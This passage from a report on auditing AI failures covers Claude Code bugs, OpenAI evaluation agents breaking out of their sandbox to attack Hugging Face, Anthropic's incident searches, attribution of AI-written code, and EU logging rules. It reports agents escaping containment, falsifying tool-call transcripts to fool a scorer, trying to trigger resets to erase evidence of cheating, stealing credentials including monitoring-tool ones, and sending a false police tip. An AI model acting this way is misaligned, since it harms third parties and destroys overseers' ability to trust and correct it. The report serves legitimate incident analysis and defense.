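Recording the server and software version behind each answer would help trace bad answers to their source without revealing what anyone wrote. Suppose users complain about 1% of good answers and 5% of bad ones. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers and get bad answers, the overall complaint rate rises only from 1% to about 1.03%, too little to notice. The complaint rate for the misrouted requests alone would be 5%. Anthropic does not say whether it had such records, but it says it lacked a clear way to connect complaints with its recent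 changes.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

A similar tangle occurred in Claude Code the next year. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

- **Less reasoning by default (4 March to 7 April).** Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning because long delays made the program seem frozen. Users later said that they preferred better answers.
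- **Lost reasoning (26 March to 10 April).** To save time and computing costs, the software was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it do this at every later turn, so the agent kept working without its earlier reasons.
- **Shorter replies (16 to 20 April).** A new line in the system prompt limited the length of the model's messages. It passed several weeks of testing, but a broader set of tests later included one on which performance fell by 3%.

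Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the bug that lost the reasoning. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and credits users' specific, reproducible reports with making the fixes possible. When Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug if it was also given the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

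This bug could also mislead an auditor. With each request, the software sent a setting that made Anthropic's servers discard the earlier reasoning. A saved copy of the conversation could contain reasoning that the model no longer received, and the auditor might conclude that the model had ignored it. To avoid this, the record needs to include the settings sent with each request as well as the text.

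### The outputs that remain

Withdrawing a model or fixing a server changes only future outputs. Code that contains an error stays in use, as do documents, database changes and decisions based on a bad answer. The GPT-4o update may have led users to make harmful decisions, since OpenAI says it could encourage anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and a rollback could not undo what they had done on its advice. If a user continued an old conversation after the rollback, the restored model would also receive the earlier flattering replies as part of its input.

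Companies that used a faulty model have to find and repair the artifacts it produced for them. The model's name is not enough to identify these artifacts, because Anthropic's 2025 faults affected only some answers from models whose names never changed. Suppose a company sent 10,000 requests to Sonnet 4 in mid-August, when Anthropic was misrouting about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 80 of the company's answers would have come from the wrong servers, but it could not tell which. It could use the published dates to list the artifacts from that period and start by checking those that had no independent test and could do the most harm. It could make this list only if it had recorded which model produced each artifact and when.

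Teams that regenerate an artifact with the repaired model still have to correct any effects of the old version, such as wrong invoices that a billing script has already sent. In April 2026, Anthropic reset the usage limits of all Claude Code subscribers, which compensated them for some of their wasted use but did not fix their code.

### Reporting bias

These cases can't be used to estimate how often agents destroy data or how often owners recover it. A deletion that the user reverses a minute later is unlikely to be reported. Suppose agents cause 1,000 deletions, owners easily reverse 950 of them without publicity, and 20 of the other 50 reach the news. A researcher who saw only those 20 would conclude that recovery is usually difficult, although 95% of the deletions were easy to reverse. Reporting can also make recovery look easier than it is, because a company may hide a serious permanent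 loss to protect its reputation, while a dramatic recovery makes a good story.

Publicity also depends on who suffers the loss. Lemkin and Crane told their stories on X, and the agents' apologies made the stories easy to retell. Public databases are skewed toward such publicized incidents. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page lists three reports of the PocketOS incident, and its *SaaStr* page lists five of the Replit incident. Several reports may repeat the same post, so more reports do not necessarily mean more independent evidence. Model developers that publish detailed accounts of their failures, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, can look less reliable than competitors that say nothing.

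Incident counts from companies that sell protection need particular caution. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but Cyera sells data security software and benefits if customers see the problem as large. The list may be a useful source of cases to investigate, but 188 incidents in a million agent runs would be a far higher rate than 188 in ten billion. To estimate the rate, researchers would need the total number of runs and a record of every destructive action, including those that someone reversed at once. Cloud providers could collect part of this from their own deletion and restoration logs, if those logs distinguished agents from other programs. Railway's API, however, handled the PocketOS request as it would have handled one from an ordinary script.

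## Investigations of unauthorized AI agent actions in 2026

People notice a missing database within minutes, but break-ins by AI agents in 2026 went unexplained for much longer. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to an attack on another company, and Anthropic discovered one of its own incidents about seven months after it happened. Investigators then had to reconstruct the events from the surviving records.

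### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model with ExploitGym, a set of tasks that each require an agent to exploit a particular software flaw. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages through a server that supplied them with software packages, and some used the server to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, gaining administrator-level access to parts of its systems and downloading four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI identified them as its own on 20 July. The agent counts come from *Brief independent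 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models independently, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### Matching the logs of two companies

Hugging Face's own logs covered what reached its systems but not what the agents had prepared elsewhere. The agents had worked from a sandbox that someone else was renting from Modal, a cloud provider. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from this sandbox. According to the company's summary, reproduced in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, it recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, sorted them into some 6,280 groups and matched them with its own logs to connect commands with their effects.

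The number of actions is a poor guide to the damage. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to a cloud service, they used an option that only simulates the result. An auditor with a log of only command names, without their options or results, would have overestimated the damage.

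Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company used AI to analyse the logs in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. The company switched to running GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own hardware, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. It advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

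Hugging Face did not have the agents' reasoning text, so it could only infer why they had attacked. It concluded that "the agent" wanted to steal the solutions to its test. Wijk and colleagues, who had the reasoning text and the messages, found hundreds of agents that seemed mainly interested in how the scoring program worked. Many already believed that their own task had no legitimate solution. But OpenAI, which also had the reasoning text, describes the aim as finding or stealing solutions. The agents did download private test material, which is consistent with either explanation.

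OpenAI and Hugging Face had been investigating the same attack without knowing it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files it had preserved from an account on an outside storage platform, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them after its own break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this reply as the moment OpenAI realised what had happened. Hugging Face had also come across the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account. These two matches are much stronger evidence of a single attack than the credentials, which might have matched by coincidence because the agents had found some of theirs on public websites.

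### How complete the investigators' data were

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They began with about 80 transcripts and ended with about 1,300, plus a copy of the message board containing more than 70,000 messages and files.

The investigators' early data would have given a misleading picture. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test this selection, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They could trace only 3 of the 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then assembled a larger set containing every ExploitGym run from those dates whose transcript mentioned the board.

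In the larger set, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the probable author of 6 more. They estimate that the set captures slightly over 90% of the board's activity, though with a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be between 86% and 97%. The extra data changed their findings as well as their confidence, because they learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified some tool calls. Any auditor with two logs of the same events can run this kind of test by sampling entries from one and looking for them in the other.

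Even the final data had gaps. Some arose because each agent's container, the isolated environment it worked in, occasionally reset to an earlier state.

| Gap | Extent | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No times for single actions | All transcripts | Investigators had to estimate the order of events across agents |
| Activity lost in container resets | About 3–4% of activity after agents found the board | Some messages have no matching action |
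| Transcripts that stop too early | Unknown number | Investigators could not see how those runs ended |
| Messages sent through other channels | Up to 5% of those on the package server, and some elsewhere | The copy of the board is incomplete |
| Late copy of the board | Made on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access | Agents could have changed messages, though the investigators think it unlikely |
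| Events before 6 July | One transcript | Investigators could not study the earlier message board |
| Falsified tool calls | At least 96 transcripts, or over 7% | The recorded command or result may be false |

The missing times could have made it impossible to tell which agent discovered something first. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them within the limits of the investigation, although it looked up 20 exact times as a check. The investigators therefore searched for moments when an agent had seen the real time in a tool's result, and estimated the times of the actions in between. When they tested this method on about 139,000 known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because the known times tend to occur close together, where estimates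 are easiest.

The resets were rollbacks that destroyed evidence. Each one returned an agent's memory to an earlier point and removed its recent activity from the transcript, but left its messages on the board. One agent later saw messages it could not remember sending. Others tried to trigger resets to remove evidence of cheating, apparently without success. If OpenAI had stored the transcript outside the state that a reset restored, the record of that activity would have survived and agents would have gained nothing by triggering resets.

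At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time for unknown reasons. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the runs. A log entry recording why each run ended would have settled the question.

The records were more informative about why the agents began looking for help. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. But agents with hard tasks also tend to work longer, and participation rose with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed. The comparison does not separate the effect of an impossible task from that of a long run.

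### Falsified transcripts

In at least 96 transcripts, the record of a tool call differs from what happened. For example, one agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of this kind. The true number is probably higher, because their automated search missed at least one known case and subtle falsifications would be harder to notice.

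The agents wanted to fool an automated scorer that they believed would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task in the permitted way. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI's scoring included no such check. If an agent's score depends on its transcript, the agent has a reason to falsify the transcript, even if the developer keeps it mainly for audits.

It helped the investigators that the agents had to prepare each falsification with actions that remained visible in the transcript, and that they wrote openly about it in their reasoning text, which they did not try to alter. The investigators also found no case in which an agent had changed existing entries. Future agents may be less open. Dai and colleagues propose a second recorder that the agent cannot write to. This would have exposed the false results, but only if it ran on separate equipment, because some agents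 had gained control of the machine that carried out their commands.

The two reports on the incident seem to disagree about how much this mattered. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found false results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. OpenAI's statement comes from a discussion that also covers training, so it may refer to other runs or to a different log. Neither report explains the difference, possibly because they came out on the same day and the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand.

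### Analysis by unreliable agents

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. At an average of two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read each one and 65 years of full-time work to read all 1,300.

Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The team used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. Like Hugging Face, the team had trouble with safeguards that blocked the material, until OpenAI switched these off for them.

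The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made serious errors. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were studying. In one case, an agent in the attack had submitted a malicious code change with a harmless description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that the description was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first had been too critical, partly because other agents had approved the change.

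GPT-5.6 Sol also had a conflict of interest, since about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but say they could have missed some. They checked as much as they could by hand and believe a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. Having another company's model repeat part of the analysis would have reduced the conflict, although OpenAI might have objected to sharing confidential transcripts with it.

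The investigators could not run the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had encrypted it, withdrawn it even from its own researchers, and had reported its weights locked down by 23 July, six days before the investigators arrived. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it ruled out resampling. The findings about motive therefore rely on what the agents wrote, the kind of evidence that misled Anthropic in its first account of its own incidents. OpenAI has kept the model in restricted storage, so investigators may still be able to test it in an isolated environment.

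### Objections to the scope

The investigation is open to criticism because OpenAI helped decide what it would cover. OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators. This scope left out the first unauthorised messages in May, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the origin of the behaviour in training, and the quality of OpenAI's response. Readers therefore cannot use the report to judge whether OpenAI should have acted sooner. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of reasoning text, and OpenAI allowed them to publish 30 of these word for word.

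METR also has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it examines. Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected some judgement calls during drafting and editing.

The investigators reply that they stand by their substantive conclusions on the agreed questions. They took no payment apart from the credits, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where the report says so. They also note that OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them much more data, and they consider early access worth having while a company's own inquiry is still under way. This is a good defence of the findings about the agents' behaviour, because the investigators tested the completeness of their data and published the result. It does not apply to the excluded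 questions, on which OpenAI was reporting on itself.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several opportunities to stop the agents. Its technical report gives the following sequence:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it was not allowed to.
- **27 June.** A security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package server to exchange messages. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.
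- **5 July.** The server had failed late the day before under the agents' heavy use. Staff investigating another alert found that someone had gained administrator access. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials.
- **7 July.** OpenAI resumed the tests with a rebuilt server that blocked the known flaw. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again.
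- **19 July.** Agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left on the server, and used it to regain administrator access.

Evidence about the messages existed in June, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand its importance. They treated the problem as a server fault and repaired the server. If the 27 June finding had been attached to the record of the July incident, whoever approved the restart could have asked whether the agents would repeat their behavior.

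Rebuilding the server erased the old messages but not what the research model had learned, which was a likely cause of the problem. OpenAI says the model was trained partly while agents had access to the earlier board and the internet. Agents set up a new board within three days of the rebuild, and OpenAI later found that such messages had become more serious during training.

Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered telling a person what was happening, but none that did.

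The events of 19 July show why a repair has to include replacing credentials. Agents had stolen the server's signing key on 13 July, and anyone with the key could create new administrator credentials. OpenAI had not noticed the theft, so the key was still valid six days later. Until OpenAI replaced it, an agent with the key could have created another account even if staff had deleted all the agents' accounts or restored the server from a clean backup.

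On 19 July the first alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An auditor should therefore compare that tool's records for the afternoon with a log the agents could not reach.

### What the companies rebuilt

OpenAI's second repair went much further than the one in early July. The company removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. It reinstalled the software on the machines it knew the agents had compromised, and began a full rebuild of the affected server cluster, along with its database and storage. It also removed the package server from the research environment. It kept copies of the agents' files before deleting them from the outside storage account. Those files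 included the credentials that linked the two companies' cases, so deleting them immediately could have delayed the discovery.

Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines and replaced the credentials the agents had obtained. It also checked its published software and found no changes. Neither company can undo the copying of private code and data. According to the summary Schneier reproduces, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared related to the tests.

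### Anthropic's searches

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to examine its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing 141,006 runs on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, involving six runs. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach at first had not noticed the break-ins, so these might never have been discovered without Anthropic's transcripts.

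That review missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic explains that it had wanted to disclose incidents quickly and had relied on an AI agent to search for them. The company found the missing set in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The set contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems in January. The July report had dated the earliest incidents to April.

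Preparing data for outsiders exposed an error before they had started work. Retention also mattered, because if Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, those from the January run would probably have been gone before anyone looked for them.

Anthropic's wider search covered about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, many tests unrelated to hacking, and the logs of agents that had worked for other agents. Claude reviewed the transcripts that a first scan had flagged and found no other incidents as severe as the four.

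The search found all four known incidents, but this is only moderately reassuring. A search that caught half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06), so four successes cannot rule out a fairly high miss rate. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search. And Claude may have the same weakness as the offline monitor that treated Mythos 5's claims to be in a simulation as true. Anthropic could measure the miss rate better by hiding several kinds of artificial incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

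A search for serious break-ins can also miss lesser harm. In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes actions Claude took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

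In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website in July. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the site's operators marked the tip as spam and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Submitting a form looks like ordinary web browsing, so a scan for signs of an attack could easily miss it. A log of everything an agent sends to outside websites, with an alert for any message to a public authority, might have caught the tip the same day.

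The UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that it had found another incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. Anthropic notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access in that case.

### Terms of access for outside investigators

Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced in September, is broader than the arrangement at OpenAI.

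| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two days planned, six in the end | Eight weeks, with an option to extend |
| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July | May extend beyond the dates of the incidents |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, supplied by OpenAI on request | Wide-ranging access |
| Staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |
| Running the models | Main model unavailable | Under discussion in July |

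The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data. During the first visit, OpenAI gave them about 200 more transcripts and the full copy of the message board. After the visit, the investigators proposed a broader set of transcripts, but OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing one because gathering the rest would take much longer. It supplied the nearly complete set only after tests showed that the earlier selection was inadequate. An investigator with less time, or without a second log to test the selection against, might have published conclusions based on less than a third of the activity.

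Anthropic has also published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so outsiders can check parts of its account without an agreement. They can compare the model's claims about being in a simulation with the tool results it had just received. For the attack on Hugging Face, the public has only the two companies' accounts, the investigators' report and the short excerpts that OpenAI allowed.

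## What is recorded in practice and what the law requires

OpenAI and Anthropic could reconstruct the incidents of 2026 because they had stored huge numbers of transcripts. Many organisations that use AI-written code lack even a list of that code. If the model that wrote it later proves faulty, they do not know which artifacts to check.

### How much AI-written code researchers can identify

Public software repositories give the best measurements, because anyone can read their history. Developers save their work in units called commits, each with an author and a message. They often submit a group of commits as a pull request, which someone reviews before merging it into the project. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of trace.

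| Trace | Example | What the search found |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | Claude's account as author | 28,154 Claude Code commits by October 2025 |
| Text in the commit message | "Generated by Replit" | 385,668 Replit commits by December 2024 |
| A suffix on the developer's name | "(aider)" | 25,215 commits by 355 developers using Aider by December 2024 |
| A configuration file for the agent | A file of rules for Cursor | 28,909 projects set up for Cursor by December 2024, with no commits that the search could attribute to it |

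Any one of these searches misses most of the activity. All the methods together found 850,157 Claude Code commits by October 2025; a search for Claude's account alone would have found 3.3% of them. Khosravani and Mockus checked 495 matches by hand. All of the account matches were correct, as were 79% to 87% of the name matches, depending on the period. They could not measure how much AI-written code leaves no trace, so their totals are minimums.

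The choice between counting commits and counting pull requests matters just as much. OpenAI's Codex had opened 814,522 pull requests in AIDev, a separate dataset, compared with 5,137 for Claude Code, but the search found only 843 Codex commits. Khosravani and Mockus attribute the low commit count to teams often squashing a Codex pull request into a single new commit, which erases the agent's name. A company that searched only its merged history for Codex might therefore conclude that nobody had used it.

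Branch names that identify a coding agent's work can also disappear, because teams commonly delete a branch once they have merged it. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reports about 28,000 matches on GitHub for the coding agent Sweep by branch name, but only about 1,000 by commit author.

Configuration files show that developers set up a project for an agent, but not which code the agent wrote. Among projects with Claude configuration files, 64% also had commits marked as Claude's. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) reports a similar figure for five tools, with marked commits in 3,392 of 4,738 configured repositories (72%). In the rest, developers may have stopped using the agent or used it without leaving a mark in the commits.

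### Detecting AI-written code without a mark

A company that has not marked its agents' work might try to recognise it from its content. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established repositories. The researchers used agents' signatures to label the commits, removed the signatures, and trained programs to tell agents' commits from people's. About 6% of the recent commits came from agents.

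The best detector for the full test set gave a random agent commit a higher score than a random human one 86% of the time. It is still of limited use because human commits are much more common. In 10,000 commits with this mix, about 590 would be by agents. The detector would flag about 880 commits, roughly 290 by agents and 590 by people, and would miss the other 300 agent commits.

Some of those apparent false alarms may be correct detections, because commits were labelled "human" if they had no recognised AI signature. Horikawa and colleagues cite an earlier study that found agents' identifiers in 5% of 6,618 pull requests labelled as human. The detector's true precision could therefore be somewhat higher than the measured 33%.

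A bigger weakness is that the detectors relied mainly on message length. In a typical repository, Claude Code's messages had a median of 73 words, compared with 10 for people's. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size from the same repository and month, their main detector ranked Claude Code's commits above people's only 54% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A developer who asked the agent for short messages would probably defeat the detector. Detectors also did badly on agents absent from their training data, and their accuracy on Copilot fell over ten months as the form of its messages changed.

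A close reading of code may not reveal whether a person or an AI wrote it. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, with no agent signature. The project's maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, while the contributor said that AI had only completed lines. No one can tell from the public record who was right. Content detection can help a team choose which commits to review first, but an audit needs a record made when the code is written.

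### Ways of marking it

Commits made with an AI agent are usually marked by a trailer, a line at the end of the commit message such as "Co-authored-by: Claude". The trailer takes no effort to add and stays with the commit. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) notes that agents capitalize it inconsistently, so a search has to ignore case.

Trailers are optional. Claude Code lets users replace its trailer with any text, and Cursor lets them turn its trailer off. A trailer can also credit an AI tool that wasn't used. In April 2026 a Microsoft employee changed a default in the code editor VS Code. According to It's FOSS, the editor then added Copilot as co-author to commits written entirely without it. Microsoft reversed the change after developers noticed, but an auditor who relied on the affected trailers would attribute people's mistakes to Copilot.

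The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* calls for an "Assisted-by" line with the agent's name and model version. It also forbids agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, which a person uses to take responsibility for the contribution. *coding-assistants* (Brauner, July 2026) proposes shortening the "Assisted-by" line to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that model names advertise proprietary software and add little useful information.

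An audit after a faulty model release needs the model version, because it identifies the commits to recheck. Someone reviewing a patch may not need it, since they have to read the code whoever wrote it. But a detailed mark is useless if people remove it. When forwarding Brauner's patch, the documentation maintainer Jonathan Corbet wrote that at least one other maintainer already stripped these lines before applying patches, and asked whether the shorter form would end the practice.

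A trailer covers a whole commit, and people often edit an agent's work before or after committing it. In January 2026, the coding company Cursor published Agent Trace, a format for recording the origin of individual lines. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) labels ranges of lines in each file as human, AI, mixed or unknown. A record can also include the model's identifier, a link to the conversation and a hash that lets software find the lines after someone moves them. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Google Jules, Cloudflare and Vercel among the format's supporters.

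Cursor's format for recording AI-written code is still at version 0.1.0 and open for comments. The model and the conversation link are optional, so a valid record may contain only the fact that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50. Cursor does not specify where to store the records or how to update them when developers reorganise their version history. Its own example records fail validation because they use three-part version numbers and the published rules require two parts. The sample hashes use murmur3, which is built for speed, so they can help to find moved code but offer little protection against deliberate changes.

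Git AI, an open-source tool now part of OpenAI, stores a record of which lines an agent wrote. It marks new lines as AI-written after each agent edit. When the developer commits, it attaches a note that links each line range to an agent session. Squashing or rearranging commits usually erases attribution, so Git AI rewrites the notes when developers do either. Its known gaps include files that developers rename with `git mv`.

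If the retailer had used such a tool, an auditor could have traced the faulty line in the merge script directly to the agent session of 1 March. But the note only links to the session, so the retailer would also have had to keep the transcript. And because the note is not part of the commit's hash, someone could change it without changing the commit. These marks also cover only code, so none would appear on the 412 damaged customer records.

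### What agents' developers disclose

Records of an agent's actions are harder to survey from outside. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Ten gave users detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning, and six showed only summarised reasoning. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. For many business products, Staufer and colleagues could not tell whether customers could monitor individual runs.

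These figures describe what developers show or document. A company may store full transcripts that its users never see, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments on their entries. Such private records may make little difference to customers, who cannot use them in their own audits.

The index also shows how hard it can be for website owners to trace an agent's visit. Only seven of the 30 agents publish the stable identifiers and network addresses that a website needs to recognise them, and six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets websites verify where they came from. As Hugging Face found in July 2026, a company can have good logs of an attack and still not know whose agents carried it out.

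Agents now have more ways to do harm. Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* reports that tools that take actions, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27% of the tools agents used in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

Developers who describe their records usually keep them for debugging. Shi and DiFranzo found many traces but few means of repair in their 63 public sources. Only 6 sources clearly placed a check before a consequential action, 4 described a checker independent of the agent, and 1 explained how an affected person could challenge the result. That last source was a general work on designing AI that people can contest, not an account of an agent in use. In an example from Shi and DiFranzo, a booking agent's log shows the call to the airline's system, but the traveller never saw the final fare or the cancellation terms.

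Many monitoring products record traces in formats defined by OpenTelemetry, an open-source project. Its conventions for AI give standard names to fields such as the model, the number of tokens and the tool called. Throughout its 2025 releases, the project marked these conventions as "Development" rather than "Stable", so field names could still change. One of those releases renamed the field for the model's provider and changed how programs record prompts and replies. An auditor searching a year of traces may therefore need to look for the same fact under two names.

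The conventions also recommend that programs not record prompts and replies unless the user turns recording on. This default is sensible for privacy, but a retailer that kept it would have no copy of the wiki page or the reasoning, though it would know that its agent had called a model 40 times on 1 March and how long each call took.

### The legal duties

Few laws require such records, and most of those that do cover narrow groups of systems or companies.

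| Law | Who has the duty | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | Build the system so that it logs events automatically | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Keep the logs they control for at least six months | The same dates |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Disputed |
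| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software makers | Disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
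| Illinois, SB 315 | Large developers of such models | Undergo an independent audit every year | 2028, for the audits |

A provider develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer uses it professionally. Whether a system is high-risk under the AI Act depends mainly on its purpose. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and border control. AI is also high-risk if it serves as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices, which are regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I. An ordinary coding agent is in neither group. Nor is an agent that merges a shop's customer records, so the retailer would have had no duty under these articles to log anything.

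The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The duties will now begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's regulator.

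The duty to mark AI-generated content did begin in August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output, and systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The article does not mention source code. The mark is meant to show that content is artificial, but an auditor needs much more information to find the model version and the run that produced a faulty document.

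### What "events" leaves open

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to allow "the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. It describes these events by purpose. They must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and they must support monitoring by the provider and the deployer.

The article is much more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. These systems must log the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article gives no such list for any other system. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act specifies no log fields for tool calls, writes to memory or delegation.

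Suppose a bank uses an agent to assess loan applications and logs the time, the applicant's number, the score and any error codes. The bank could argue that this is enough to monitor the system. But if the agent took an applicant's income from an outdated document, nobody could discover this from the log. A strict regulator might reply that using outdated documents is a risk that the log should help to identify. The law's wording supports either reading, so companies will not know what they must record until authorities or courts decide, or a standard specifies it.

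ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, is meant to do that. In 2025 it was a Draft International Standard, the stage at which national standards bodies vote and comment on the text. Following the finished standard would still be voluntary. Under the AI Act, following it creates a presumption of compliance only after the European Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

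Another gap in the duty to keep logs is that it covers only logs under a company's own control. When an agent runs on a hosted model, the model provider may hold the prompts and replies, the agent's seller the tool calls, and the bank the changes to its own records. Each could keep its logs for six months and still nobody could match them up, because Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) do not mention a shared identifier for the run.

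### Incident reports and preserving the system

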